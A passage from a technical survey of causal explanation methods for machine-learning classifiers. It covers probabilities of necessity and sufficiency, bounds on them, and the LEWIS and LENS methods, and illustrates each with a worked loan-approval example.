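Someone who can query a classifier does not need these bounds if the features do not affect one another. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) discusses when a counterfactual is "realizable", meaning that physical operations could produce samples of it, including joint samples of several counterfactuals about the same individual. No physical operation can produce a joint sample of a patient's recovery with and without a drug, but running a classifier a second time is enough to get its decisions both with and without savings.

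The investigator can then check monotonicity instead of assuming it. Running g on the eight possible applications gives four pairs that differ only in savings. Having savings changes a refusal to an approval in two pairs and an approval to a refusal in one, so if all combinations are equally common, PNS is 1/2 and the probability of harm is 1/4. Real applicants are not spread evenly across the combinations, so the investigator also needs a sample of applications to weight the pairs. The remaining uncertainty is sampling error.

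This relies on the classifier always giving the same answer to the same form. If its output is partly random, a second run may differ for reasons unrelated to the edited entry, so the two runs are a valid comparison only if the investigator can make them use the same random numbers.

The identification problem also returns when changing one feature would change another. Suppose the lender, using f, has refused an applicant with a low income, no savings and no guarantor. If only the income entry on her form were changed to high, the lender would still refuse her. But a high income might have led her to save, and then the lender would have approved her. Her PS for income is therefore the probability that she would have had savings with a high income, given that she has none with a low one.

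The probability that a low-income person without savings would have savings if their income were high is a probability of sufficiency. Querying the classifier can't reveal it, but it can be bounded if income is exogenous. Three quarters of people with high incomes and one quarter of people with low incomes have savings, so the PNS of income for savings lies between 1/2 and 3/4. Dividing by the 3/4 of low-income people who have no savings gives a range of 2/3 to 1 for the probability of sufficiency. If a high income never prevents anyone from having savings, the probability is 2/3. Editing the form gives 0, which is outside the range because it is the answer to a different question.

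### What a diagram adds and what only a full model adds

A causal diagram records which variables affect which others, but not how. When the investigator has only logged decisions, its main use is to replace the experiment. If the diagram shows that income affects both savings and the decision, and that nothing else affects both, the investigator can compute approval rates with and without savings for each income group, then average them using each group's share of all applicants. In the example where high earners save more, this gives (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 for savings and (1/2 + 0)/2 = 1/4 for no savings, which are the rates an experiment would have found. The backdoor criterion is the general condition for choosing which variables to group by. Galhotra and colleagues use it in LEWIS to compute bounds from historical data, and exact scores when the classifier is monotone.

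Tian and Pearl's bounds assume nothing about the causal structure, so a diagram can also narrow them. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partly known diagrams to do this. But even a complete diagram would leave the refused applicant's PS between 2/3 and 1, because an arrow from income to savings does not show which people would save.

A full structural causal model determines her PS, because it contains an equation for savings and a distribution for the noise in that equation. Suppose that in one such model, half of all people save only if their income is high, a quarter always save, and a quarter never do. Her PS is then 2/3, since two thirds of the people with a low income and no savings would save if their income were high. In another model, three quarters save only if their income is high and a quarter save only if it is low, so her PS is 1.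 Both models have the same diagram and predict the same data, whether from records or from experiments on income.

Urbaniak and colleagues fit a structural model and simulate both versions of the case within it, so they do not need to assume monotonicity. They acknowledge that their results then depend on the fitted model, since many mechanisms can fit the same observations equally well, and that using a flexible neural network does not remove this ambiguity. Fitting only one of the two savings models would give a single number, which would look more certain than the range of 2/3 to 1 even though it rested on the same data.

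### More than two values

Additional values require only more runs when the model can be queried and the features are fixed, but they require new bounds when only logs or experiments are available. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (Li and Pearl, 2022) proves eight theorems that bound the probabilities for any finite number of treatments and outcomes. In its example, an elderly cancer patient wants to know how likely it is that surgery would kill him, chemotherapy would do nothing and radiation would cure him. In the invented experiment, 71% of surgery patients die, chemotherapy is ineffective for 61%, and radiation cures 63%. These rates might lead one to expect that many patients would respond in all three ways.

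The invented records, however, show that at most about 10% of patients can have this pattern. A patient with the pattern would have died if they chose surgery, seen no effect if they chose chemotherapy, and been cured if they chose radiation. Only 89 of the 900 patients who chose their own treatment had the outcome that the pattern predicts.

Li and Pearl's bounds are recursive: a bound on three hypothetical outcomes refers to bounds on two, and so on. They are also wider than necessary. Shu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*, replaced them with direct formulas. In an invented trial of three blood-pressure treatments, Li and Pearl's method puts the share of patients with a certain response pattern between 0.428 and 0.588, while the new formula puts it between 0.509 and 0.588, which shows that these patients are a majority. Shu, Wang and Li confirmed that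 their bounds were sharp by solving the linear programme numerically, but they could do this only for variables with three or four values, because the number of unknowns grows so quickly that ten treatments and ten outcomes already require 100 billion. Shu and Li's 2026 proof avoids this problem by grouping people whose differences don't matter to the question, so a PNS that involves two of the ten treatments needs only 40 unknowns.

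Continuous outcomes such as credit scores need a threshold. Kawakami, Kuroki and Tian (2024), in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous and Vector Variables*, define PNS as the probability that the outcome would be below the threshold with the contrast value and at or above it with the actual value. To get exact formulas, they assume exogeneity and a generalized form of monotonicity. If a graph had one line per applicant, showing the credit score she would have at each level of savings, the lines could rise or fall but could not cross. An applicant who would score higher than another at one level of savings would therefore never score lower at a different level. They also assume that the same range of scores is possible at every level.

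Suppose that 60% of applicants with savings of 1,000 dollars score below 700, compared with 35% of those with 10,000 dollars. Under these assumptions, the PNS of the larger savings is the difference, 0.25. PN is 0.25/0.65, or about 0.38, and PS is 0.25/0.60, or about 0.42. Kawakami and colleagues extend the result to several treatments and outcomes at once, and to subgroups. The subgroup analysis needs weaker assumptions, since exogeneity has to hold only among people with the same background.

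Exact answers depend on using the same threshold for both outcomes. Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*, allow two thresholds, so one can ask whether an applicant who scored at least 700 would have scored below 650, rather than just below 700, with less in savings. Monotonicity then no longer gives an exact answer, because it fixes the direction of the effect but not its size. If 45% of applicants with 1,000 dollars in savings score below 650, the paper's formulas put PN between 0.15 and 0.69 under exogeneity alone. Assuming that more savings never lower a score reduces the upper bound to 0.38 but leaves the lower bound at 0.15, since savings could still have no effect on many people. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) finds that PN is also not determined for outcomes in ordered categories,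 even when the distribution of outcomes under each condition is known.

Chaoge and colleagues suggest a weaker assumption than monotonicity for cases where a treatment may harm some people. They describe the link between a person's two potential outcomes with a copula, a function that combines two distributions into a joint one, and let experts restrict how strong the link can be. Often an expert can say only that the link is positive, meaning that applicants who would score well with large savings would also tend to score well with small ones. With a Gaussian copula, the most common kind, this assumption alone would narrow the range in the credit example from 0.15–0.69 to 0.15–0.45.

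## LEWIS: scoring single attributes with a causal diagram

LEWIS is for someone who has a lender's records and knows roughly how applicants' characteristics affect one another, but doesn't know the lender's decision rule. Galhotra and colleagues use it to estimate PN, PS and PNS for each attribute, then use PS to advise refused applicants on what to change. According to Wang, Galhotra and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration of Generating Explanations for Black-Box Algorithms Using Lewis*, the system needs only a record of the classifier's inputs and outputs, not access to its internals.

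### Records, a diagram and an ordering

The user supplies a causal diagram of the attributes along with the records. In the demonstration system, users draw the diagram on screen or edit a ready-made one. The ready-made diagram for German Credit, a public dataset of bank customers rated as good or bad risks, assumes that nothing a customer can change affects her age or sex. Wang and colleagues say that a standard learning algorithm could also produce the diagram.

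LEWIS also needs the values of each attribute in order, because x is always the higher value of the pair and should be the more favourable one. Some attributes, such as the purpose of a loan, have no natural order. *Causal Explanations with LEWIS*, a tutorial for the version of the method in the LiNGAM causal discovery package, sorts values by how often each one goes with a positive outcome in the data. This can give the wrong order if a value is common among people who succeed for other reasons. The user must also divide numerical attributes into bands, and the tutorial uses five for each.

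### Scores for everyone, a group or one person

LEWIS computes the three probabilities within a context k, a set of attribute values that the people in question share. For example, PN becomes PN(k) = P( Y(x′) = y′ | x, y, k ), and PS and PNS also condition on k.

An empty context k gives a global score for the whole population. If k is high income, the scores describe only high earners. In the loan classifier with independent coin flips, the PS of savings is 1/3 globally, but 1 among high earners and 0 among low earners. A bank that wanted to promote saving would learn more from the scores for the two income groups than from the global score. In German Credit, Wang and colleagues find that the state of a customer's checking account has a higher necessity score among younger people than among older ones.

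For an individual explanation, LEWIS puts all of the person's attributes into the context. This causes a problem when the attribute being scored affects some of the others. If a high income leads people to save, then holding savings fixed hides part of income's effect. When calculating advice on which attributes an individual should change, *Feature Attribution and Recourse via Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) therefore excludes from the context everything that those attributes affect.

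The resulting score is less specific to the individual than it looks. In the earlier population, three quarters of high earners and one quarter of low earners have savings. An applicant from this population has a low income, no savings and no guarantor. The context for her income can include her lack of a guarantor but not her lack of savings, so her score is the PS of income among all low earners without a guarantor, which is 3/4. This group includes the quarter who already have savings. If a high income never stops anyone from saving, they would certainly get the loan with a high income, and her own probability, given that she has no savings, is only 2/3.

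### The largest score over all pairs of values

When an attribute has several values, LEWIS compares pairs of values and reports the largest score as the attribute's global score. Suppose the lender records income in four bands and treats the top two as high. Moving from the third band to the fourth has a PNS of 0, while moving from the second to the third has a PNS of 3/4, so income's global score is 3/4. This score measures the most an attribute can matter, which may be much more than it matters for typical differences between applicants.

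Taking a maximum also favours overestimates, especially when some bands contain few people. The LiNGAM tutorial simulates 1,000 cases and trains a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. In the equation that generated the outcome, raising the feature x3 makes a positive outcome slightly less likely. Yet the highest PNS for x3, 0.26, is for a rise from the lowest band to the next. The forest may have learned a spurious pattern or the estimate may be poor, and a reader cannot tell which from the reported maximum.

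Galhotra and colleagues take the maximum separately for each of the three probabilities, so a feature's PN and PS may refer to different changes. LiNGAM finds the pair of values with the largest PNS and reports the PN and PS of that pair. For one feature in the tutorial, this lowers the reported PS from 0.65 to 0.62. LiNGAM's convention is easier to interpret because all three probabilities refer to the same change.

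LEWIS gives an individual two numbers for each attribute. The positive contribution compares her value with lower ones to measure how much it helps her, and the negative contribution compares it with higher ones to measure how much it hurts her chances. Someone with a middling credit history can have both, since people like her might have been refused the loan with a worse history and might have been approved with a better one.

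### Attributes that the model never reads

An attribute can have a positive score even if it isn't an input to the classifier. Suppose the lender's form has no entry for employment, but 3/4 of people with a steady job have a high income, compared with 1/4 of those without one. Savings and guarantors are still independent coin flips, and nothing else affects both employment and the decision. With a job, the probability of approval is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and without one it is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If a job never lowers anyone's income, the PNS of employment is the difference, 3/8. An investigator who only edited entries on the form would miss this effect.

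This makes LEWIS suitable for checking whether sex or race affects decisions through other attributes. It also produces some of the clearest disagreements with other methods. For one German Credit customer classified as a bad risk, Wang and colleagues report that LEWIS ranks age much higher than SHAP and LIME do (LIME approximates the classifier near one case with a simpler model). They attribute the difference to the influence of age on credit history.

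A high score of this kind depends on both the lender's rule and causal relationships in the world. The score of 3/8 for employment would fall to 0 if jobs stopped affecting incomes, even if the lender never changed its rule. A single score does not separate these two influences, as someone would need to do to judge whether the lender should change its rule.

### Bounds within a context

Without monotonicity, records and a diagram usually give only a range. In a context k, the bounds on PN are:

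- Lower: [ P(x, y | k) + P(x′, y | k) − P(y | do(x′), k) ] / P(x, y | k)
- Upper: [ P(y′ | do(x′), k) − P(x′, y′ | k) ] / P(x, y | k)

A lower bound below 0 becomes 0, and an upper bound above 1 becomes 1. The denominator of both fractions is the share of people in the context who have savings and a loan, since PN concerns only them.

In the upper bound, P(y′ | do(x′), k) is the share of people the lender would refuse if nobody had savings. Some of them already have no savings and no loan, and subtracting P(x′, y′ | k) removes them. The bound assumes that everyone left over now has savings and a loan, and would lose the loan without the savings.

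The lower bound comes from counting the people who would keep their loans without savings. If nobody had savings, the lender would approve a share P(y | do(x′), k). Subtracting the share of people who already have a loan without savings leaves the largest possible share who have savings and would keep their loans without them. The remaining savers with loans must have been approved because of their savings.

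The bounds on PS follow by exchanging y with y′ and x with x′:

- Lower: [ P(x′, y′ | k) + P(x, y′ | k) − P(y′ | do(x), k) ] / P(x′, y′ | k)
- Upper: [ P(y | do(x), k) − P(x, y | k) ] / P(x′, y′ | k)

For PNS, the bounds from the two approval rates under intervention apply within each context just as they do in the whole population.

In the population where high earners save more, the approval rates under intervention are 1/2 with savings and 1/4 without. Combined with the records, these rates bound the PN of savings between 1/2 and 5/6 and the PS between 1/7 and 2/7. Under the lender's rule, the true PN is 1/2 and the true PS is 1/7, the lower end of each range.

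### The back-door formulas

If the classifier is monotone in the attribute, the ranges shrink to single numbers. Galhotra and colleagues need a set of variables C that, together with the context, satisfies the backdoor criterion. In other words, grouping people by C and k must remove all confounding between the attribute and the classifier's inputs. The scores are then:

- PN(k) = [ Σ P(y′ | c, x′, k) P(c | x, k) − P(y′ | x, k) ] / P(y | x, k)
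- PS(k) = [ Σ P(y | c, x, k) P(c | x′, k) − P(y | x′, k) ] / P(y′ | x′, k)
- PNS(k) = Σ [ P(y | c, x, k) − P(y | c, x′, k) ] P(c | k)

Each sum runs over all the values c of C. In the example, C is income and the context is empty.

The sum in the formula for PN is the refusal rate that savers would face without their savings. It takes the refusal rate of actual non-savers at each income, P(y′ | c, x′, k), and weights it by the share of savers with that income, P(c | x, k). The refusal rate among non-savers is 1/2 at a high income and 1 at a low income. Three quarters of savers have a high income, so the sum is 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1 = 5/8.

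The lender refuses 1/4 of savers. By monotonicity, it would also refuse them if they had no savings. Subtracting this 1/4 from the 5/8 of savers who would be refused without savings leaves 3/8 who would lose their loans. Dividing by the 3/4 of savers who have loans gives a PN of 1/2.

PS is the probability that a refused applicant without savings would be approved if they had savings. With savings, 1/4 of non-savers would be approved, because a quarter of them have a high income and savings would secure the loan for all of those. Currently 1/8 of non-savers are approved and 7/8 are refused, so PS is (1/4 − 1/8) / (7/8) = 1/7. PNS covers all applicants, so it weights each income by its share of the whole population, and it comes to 1/4.

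These weights are easy to get wrong. In *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery*, Takahashi, Shimizu and Tanaka (2024) print the formula for PN with the population-wide rate P(y′ | do(x′)) where the sum over savers should be. The two are equal if savings are exogenous. Savings are not exogenous in the example, so the printed formula would give them a PN of 2/3 instead of 1/2.

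The source code of LiNGAM uses the right weights but skips every group in which people with the higher value are never approved. Those groups count for PN because savers in them are refused and would also be refused without savings. The lender never approves low earners, so the code would drop them from the sum while still subtracting their refusals, and would return a PN of 1/6. The code also replaces negative results with 0, although a clearly negative result would usefully warn that the diagram is wrong or that the attribute harms some people.

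The formulas also require data on both kinds of people in every group. If the records included no low earners with savings, their approval rate could not be calculated directly. LiNGAM estimates these rates with random forests, which always produce a number, but for a combination missing from the records, that number is based on other applicants.

### Recourse as an integer programme

Recourse is advice on what a person who was refused could change to get a different decision. Galhotra and colleagues look for the least burdensome change that has a high enough PS. The user specifies which attributes the person can act on, how burdensome each change would be, and a threshold α for the probability of success.

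LEWIS formulates the search as an integer programme, an optimization problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Each possible new value of each actionable attribute has an unknown that is 1 if the person should adopt that value and 0 if not. The programme minimizes the total cost of the adopted values, while allowing each attribute at most one new value and requiring the PS of the whole set of changes to be at least α.

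PS is a fraction, which is awkward for a solver. Replacing it with its lower bound and multiplying out gives a simpler condition:

P(y | â, k) ≥ P(y | a, k) + α P(y′ | a, k)

Here a is the person's current values of the actionable attributes and â is the new ones. The right-hand side is a constant known in advance from the records. If 20% of people like her are approved now and α is 0.9, the new approval rate must be at least 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92. For the left-hand side, LEWIS models the logit of the approval probability (a transformed version that can take any value) as a weighted sum of the attributes, which turns the condition into a single linear constraint.

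This makes the programme fast but limits the rules it can represent. A weighted sum can reproduce the loan classifier by giving two points for income and one each for savings and a guarantor, with three needed for approval. But a rule that requires either both income and savings or both a guarantor and collateral cannot be written as a weighted sum. For such a rule, the programme could recommend a change that does not work or miss an easier one that does.

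The threshold also applies to the group of people who share the context, who may differ from the person receiving the advice. Suppose α is 0.7 and the applicant with a low income, no savings and no guarantor can change only her income. The exact PS for her context is 3/4, so raising her income meets the threshold, although her own chance of success is 2/3, which is below it. If α is 0.9, no change she can make meets the threshold, and the right advice is that raising her income alone is not a reliable way to get a loan.

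In the demonstration, LEWIS recommended that one refused customer raise her checking account balance above 200 Deutschmarks and shorten the loan to under ten months. With a threshold of 0.9, it recommended that an older man with low savings and a poor credit history improve only his credit history. Galhotra and colleagues applied that change to his record and confirmed that the decision changed.

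### How well the scores did in tests

Galhotra and colleagues tested LEWIS on German Credit and three other public datasets: Adult (predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000), COMPAS (the risk that a defendant will reoffend) and Drug (a survey of drug use). Nobody knows the true scores for these data, so the comparisons with SHAP and LIME rest on whether LEWIS's rankings look plausible. Wang and colleagues say that LEWIS and SHAP give similar global rankings for German Credit, and where the rankings agree, the causal diagram has made little visible difference. The two methods do rank the customer's age differently, and LEWIS's ranking is correct there only if its diagram is correct.

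The team also generated synthetic data from a causal model that resembles German Credit. Because they wrote the model's equations, they could compute the true scores and check the estimates against them. They then made the classifier violate monotonicity to different degrees. The estimates' errors stayed below 5% as long as the team's measure of the violation was under 0.25.

This is reassuring about mild violations, but the result depends on how many people a violation affects. With a correct diagram and unlimited data, the formula underestimates PNS by exactly the share of people whom the higher value harms. Under the rule g, which refuses some low earners because they have savings, the error would be 25 percentage points. An investigator who has only the records cannot measure this share.

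The test of recourse used 1,000 randomly chosen synthetic cases with negative decisions and a threshold of 0.9, and measured the size of a change by its number of steps. LEWIS recommended improving credit history, which in the synthetic world also improved other attributes. An earlier method by Ustun and colleagues, which treats features as independent, recommended changing several attributes at once, such as savings, housing and the credit limit. The comparison confirms that the programme finds changes with few steps when it has the right diagram. The test could hardly have favoured the other method, because the data contained dependencies that LEWIS received as input and the other method ignores.

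The programme also scales well. In a diagram with 100 variables, increasing the number of actionable attributes from 5 to 100 raised the number of constraints from 6 to 101 and the running time from 1.65 to 8.35 seconds.

In *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2021 Paper*, Anadiotis independently reran the experiments and reproduced the key findings. Some figures differed slightly, but this did not affect the conclusions. Because he used the original scripts and data, his report supports the calculations but does not show whether the diagrams describe real borrowers.

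### When nobody knows the diagram

The most common criticism of LEWIS is that users rarely have the causal diagram it takes as input. According to Takahashi and colleagues, LEWIS without a diagram assumes no confounding, so that the approval rate of people with savings equals the rate under an intervention. In the population where high earners save more, this assumption would give savings a PN of 5/6 instead of 1/2.

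They tested how much the diagram matters by generating data on an outcome and two features, X and Z, from five causal diagrams. They drew 5,000 cases per run and averaged the scores over 100 runs. With linear equations, X had a PNS of about 0.50 when X affected Z and Z affected the outcome. When Z instead affected both X and the outcome, the PNS of X was 0, although X is correlated with the outcome in both cases.

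That 0 is questionable as an explanation of a classifier. X does not affect the real outcome in the second diagram, but a classifier trained on such data may still use X to predict it, and changing X would then change the prediction. A diagram for LEWIS should therefore have an arrow to the prediction from every input that the model uses, whether or not that input affects the real outcome. One remedy proposed by Takahashi and colleagues does this by treating every feature as a direct cause of the target, so an algorithm has to discover only the arrows among the features.

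On artificial data with eight variables, they found that causal discovery combined with suitable prior information of this kind recovered the true scores better than using no diagram. They then applied the approach to credit ratings from Shiga Bank, a regional bank in Japan, and described this as the first real application of counterfactual probability scores with an estimated diagram. The application shows that the method can be used and gives explanations that the researchers find useful, but the accuracy of those explanations is still unknown because the bank's data contain no true scores.

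A more cautious option is to compute bounds. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* treats what is known about the causal structure as constraints on an optimization problem, so an investigator can leave out arrows she is unsure of and accept wider bounds.

In *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) study classifiers that predict from seismic features whether a drilling site contains oil or gas. They argue that LEWIS has very limited use in sparse data with many features, because confounders and chance correlations make a causal structure difficult to establish. Their own method changes one feature at a time and counts how often the prediction changes. It needs no diagram because it makes a strong assumption about the causal structure, namely that the features are independent.

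The features must also be things that can have causes and effects, such as income, rather than single pixels of a photograph. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) points out that a causal model over the input features works only when the features are meaningful concepts.

### Do attributions have to be causal?

Galhotra and colleagues justify these demands on the user by arguing that methods such as SHAP and LIME can give "incorrect and misleading explanations", mainly because they rely on correlations between inputs and outputs. They also criticize methods that look for the smallest change to a form that would reverse a decision, because that change may be impossible to make in reality without changing other things too.

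Watson and colleagues object to the charge because they read it as rejecting all non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency. But the workshop paper makes the charge against existing attribution methods, so the two groups disagree less than the quotation suggests. Watson and colleagues also accept that anyone planning to change the real world must account for causal relationships, and one of their experiments uses a structural causal model for this reason.

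How strong this criticism is depends on what the applicant wants to know. If she asks what would happen if she found a better-paid job, an answer that ignores the effect of income on savings can mislead her. If she asks which entries on her form the lender's program used, she doesn't need a diagram of the outside world, because editing an entry and rerunning the program is already an intervention on the program. SHAP also computes predictions for altered inputs, so it is unfair to call it purely associational when it replaces entries independently of the others.

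Watson and colleagues also object that LEWIS scores attributes one at a time, an objection that applies even when the diagram is correct. A list of these scores would not show that the applicant with all three features needs at least one of savings and a guarantor. The definitions of PN and PS allow sets of attributes, and LEWIS's recourse programme already changes several at once, but LEWIS does not look for sets that matter together when it computes attributions.

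## LENS: finding small sets of features that suffice

LENS (Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency) scores sets of features and returns the smallest sets that suffice for a prediction. For the applicant with income, savings and a guarantor, it can report that income and savings are enough to secure the loan, and so are income and a guarantor. Watson and colleagues presented the method at a conference in 2021 and published a longer defence of its definitions in *Minds and Machines* in 2022.

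### What the user has to specify

LENS needs a classifier to query, a context, a list of factors and an order of preference among the factors.

The context is a probability distribution over the samples on which LENS runs the model. It combines an input, the case to be explained, with a reference, which supplies the replacement values. (LEWIS uses "context" for the attributes that a group of people share.) In the journal article, Watson and colleagues imagine a refused applicant called Anne, who could compare herself with one similar applicant who succeeded, with all successful applicants, or with those of about her age and income. The narrower the comparison, the more the explanation concerns her own case. Comparing all refused applicants with all approved ones would explain the lender's policy in general.

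Samples usually take some feature values from the input and the rest from the reference. Each sample can also include labels that the model does not receive, such as the applicant's sex or a record of which values the investigator held fixed.

A factor is a yes-or-no condition on a sample. It can concern feature values ("has savings") or labels ("income was held at Anne's value"). Labels allow the framework to handle causal questions, because a label can record that a sample comes from a population where an intervention raised everyone's income above $50,000. The user supplies a finite list of factors.

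The order of preference determines which factors LENS reports when several are good enough. Suppose Anne learns that she could get the loan with either more savings or a college degree. She has a new job and could reach the savings target within a year, whereas a degree would take years to pay off, so she ranks savings first. In most of their experiments, Watson and colleagues prefer a set of features to any larger set that contains it. For advice on what to change, they also require the preferred set to cost no more.

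### Precision and recall

Within the chosen context, LENS sufficiency is P(outcome given factor) and LENS necessity is P(factor given outcome). Watson and colleagues compare them to two standard measures of a classifier's performance. Imagine someone who predicts approval whenever an applicant has savings. The precision of this rule of thumb is the share of its predicted approvals that are real approvals, which is the LENS sufficiency of savings. Its recall is the share of real approvals that it predicts, which is the LENS necessity of savings. Among the eight equally likely applications, the counts are:

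| | Savings | No savings |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 2 | 1 |
| Refused | 2 | 3 |

Savings therefore have a LENS sufficiency of 2/4 and a LENS necessity of 2/3. Both definitions extend to a list of factors, which counts as satisfied when at least one factor holds. The list containing "high income and savings" and "high income and a guarantor" scores 1 on both measures, since an applicant gets the loan exactly when she meets at least one of these conditions.

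These scores can differ from Pearl's even when each feature is set by an independent coin flip. In the last row of the table below, the form has a fourth entry, also set by a coin flip, which the lender ignores.

| Feature | LENS sufficiency | PS | LENS necessity | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Savings | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Ignored entry | 3/8 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

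Pearl's probabilities are 0 for the ignored entry because changing it never changes a decision. LENS sufficiency also counts applicants who would have got the loan anyway, so an irrelevant factor's score equals the overall approval rate, which is 3/8 here. The factor's LENS necessity is 1/2 only because half of all applicants satisfy it. A LENS score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the outcome and the factor are in the context.

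### How Pearl's definitions fit into the framework

LENS can reproduce Pearl's probabilities if the investigator builds the context for that purpose. For savings, the investigator draws half of the samples from approved applicants with savings and removes their savings, then draws the other half from refused applicants without savings and adds savings. The factor is "savings were added".

The lender approves a third of the samples with added savings, so the factor's LENS sufficiency for approval is 1/3, which is the PS of savings. It refuses half of the samples with savings removed, so the LENS sufficiency of the negated factor for refusal is 1/2, which is the PN of savings. Watson and colleagues conclude that Pearl's necessity is a second kind of sufficiency, which measures how far the absence of the feature suffices for the other outcome.

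LENS necessity has no counterpart among Pearl's probabilities. In this context it is the share of approved samples to which the investigator added savings, or 2/5. If the context had more samples from one group than the other, this share would change, but PS and PN would not.

Watson and colleagues prefer their own definition because they consider a factor more necessary when fewer routes to the outcome avoid it. Their example has 100 loan applicants, half of whom have a college degree. The lender approves 5 of the 50 graduates and 10 of the 50 others. A third of the approved applicants have a degree, so the LENS necessity of a degree for approval is 1/3. The probability of refusal without a degree is 4/5. Using that probability to measure necessity would make a degree look important, even though graduates are approved less often. They suggest reading the 4/5 as a sign that lacking a degree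 is often sufficient for refusal.

This is a good argument against using P(refusal given no degree) to measure necessity, but PN is a different quantity. It is the proportion of the five approved graduates who would have been refused without their degrees. Even if the figures came from a randomised experiment, Tian and Pearl's bounds would allow any PN from 0 to 1.

Watson and colleagues reply that a causal account of necessity needs only the approval rates from such an experiment. They also doubt that it is meaningful to speak of two outcomes for one person when nobody can observe both. That doubt has less force for a classifier, because an investigator can run it twice and observe both outcomes.

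### How the search works

LENS looks for minimal sufficient factors. A factor is minimal if its LENS sufficiency reaches a threshold τ and no preferred factor also reaches it. The search goes as follows:

1. Draw samples from the context and run the model on each.
2. Sort the factors so that preferred ones come first.
3. Take the next factor. If LENS has already accepted a factor that is preferred to it, skip it.
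4. Otherwise, estimate its LENS sufficiency as the share of samples satisfying the factor in which the outcome occurs.
5. Accept the factor if the estimate passes. When the probabilities are exact, it only has to reach τ. When they come from a limited sample, it has to pass a binomial test, which checks that the result would be unlikely if the true value were below τ.
6. After the last factor, report the accepted ones together with their cumulative LENS necessity. This is the share of samples with the outcome that satisfy an accepted factor or any factor to which an accepted one is preferred.

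Take the applicant with all three features. For each sample, the investigator picks one of the eight subsets of features, all equally likely, holds those features at her values and redraws the others by tossing fair coins. Each factor has the form "exactly these features were held". Its LENS sufficiency is then the value function v(S) from the Shapley formula. With smaller sets preferred to larger ones that contain them, the search gives:

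| Features held | LENS sufficiency | At τ = 0.9 | At τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/8 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Income | 3/4 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Savings | 1/2 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Guarantor | 1/2 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Income and savings | 1 | Accepted | Skipped |
| Income and guarantor | 1 | Accepted | Skipped |
| Savings and guarantor | 1/2 | Rejected | Rejected |
| All three | 1 | Skipped | Skipped |

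If there are 64 samples, eight for each row, the lender approves 3 + 6 + 4 + 4 + 8 + 8 + 4 + 8 = 45 of them. At a threshold of 0.9, the two accepted pairs and the full set that contains them account for 24 approvals, so the cumulative LENS necessity is 24/45, or 0.53. At 0.7, income and the three larger sets that include it account for 30 approvals, so it is 30/45, or 0.67.

Lowering the threshold further to 0.5 would make each single feature an accepted set and raise the figure to 0.93. Watson and colleagues compare this to the trade-off between precision and recall. They suggest that users rerun LENS with different thresholds until the accepted factors cover enough of the outcome for their purposes.

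Every approved sample has a high income and either savings or a guarantor, so the 0.53 is not evidence that applicants have other ways to get a loan. It is below 1 because, in the other 21 approved samples, a coin flip happened to produce a favourable value that the investigator had not held fixed. If the factors referred to the values themselves, whatever their source, the cumulative LENS necessity of the two pairs would be 1.

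The figure also depends on how often the investigator holds each subset. If she first chose the number of features to hold, with zero to three equally likely, and then chose a subset of that size, the figure would rise from 0.53 to 0.60. The LENS sufficiency of each set would stay the same.

### Reversing the direction

The search so far puts the applicant's values into other applications and looks for sets that bring about approval. LENS can also put reference values into her application and look for sets that bring about refusal. If the reference is an applicant with nothing, the minimal sets are income alone, and savings together with the guarantor. The same two sets pass the but-for test. Each must share a feature with both sets that secure approval, because otherwise one of those would remain intact and she would keep the loan.

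A user who wants a single cause might still be dissatisfied with two pairs. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's review of research on how people explain things, describes the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that necessary causes explain better than sufficient ones. In the review's example, a beetle grows unusually long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. Temperature explains the long wings better than either mutation does, because it is necessary and neither mutation is.

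In the loan classifier, income corresponds to temperature, and savings and the guarantor correspond to the mutations. At a threshold of 0.9, LENS reports income with savings and income with the guarantor, and the reader has to notice that income appears in both pairs. At 0.7, it reports income alone, but a quarter of the samples are still refused when only income is held fixed.

### What the two theorems assume

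Watson and colleagues prove that LENS returns every minimal factor and no others if it has the exact LENS sufficiency of each factor. Exact values are realistic when the model is deterministic and the features have few enough values for the data to cover every combination, as with the eight loan applications. The guarantee applies only to factors on the user's list and to the context the user chose.

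The theorem also depends on the order of preference, which Watson and colleagues require to be transitive. If a is preferred to b and b to c, then a must be preferred to c, which makes it safe to skip a factor. They also require the order to be complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of factors, but the one they use in most experiments is not. For example, income with savings and income with a guarantor are unranked because neither contains the other.

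LENS returns both pairs for this reason. If the user ranked all the sets from best to worst, only the highest-ranked sufficient set would be minimal. If she ranked them by number of features, the pairs would tie. Both would be minimal by definition, but the procedure printed in the 2021 paper also skips factors that tie with an accepted one, so it would return only the pair it tested first. The theorem therefore requires an order in which different factors never tie, and ranking every set against every other would defeat the purpose of looking for several explanations.

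LENS can make mistakes when it has only samples. By a second theorem, no other method with the same false positive rate α identifies more of the minimal factors. The proof relies on the classical result that the binomial test is the most powerful test of whether a proportion reaches a threshold. With τ at 0.9 and α at 5%, even a set that always leads to approval needs at least 29 samples to pass this test.

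But the binomial test checks only whether a factor is sufficient, while minimality also depends on whether any factor preferred to it is sufficient. Suppose τ is 0.7 and LENS has 100 samples for each set. Income alone has a true LENS sufficiency of 0.75, but it needs at least 78 approvals to pass the test, and it gets that many in less than a third of cases. Otherwise, LENS rejects income and accepts both pairs, which are not minimal because income alone suffices. So α limits how often LENS accepts an insufficient set, but not how often it accepts a set that is larger than necessary.

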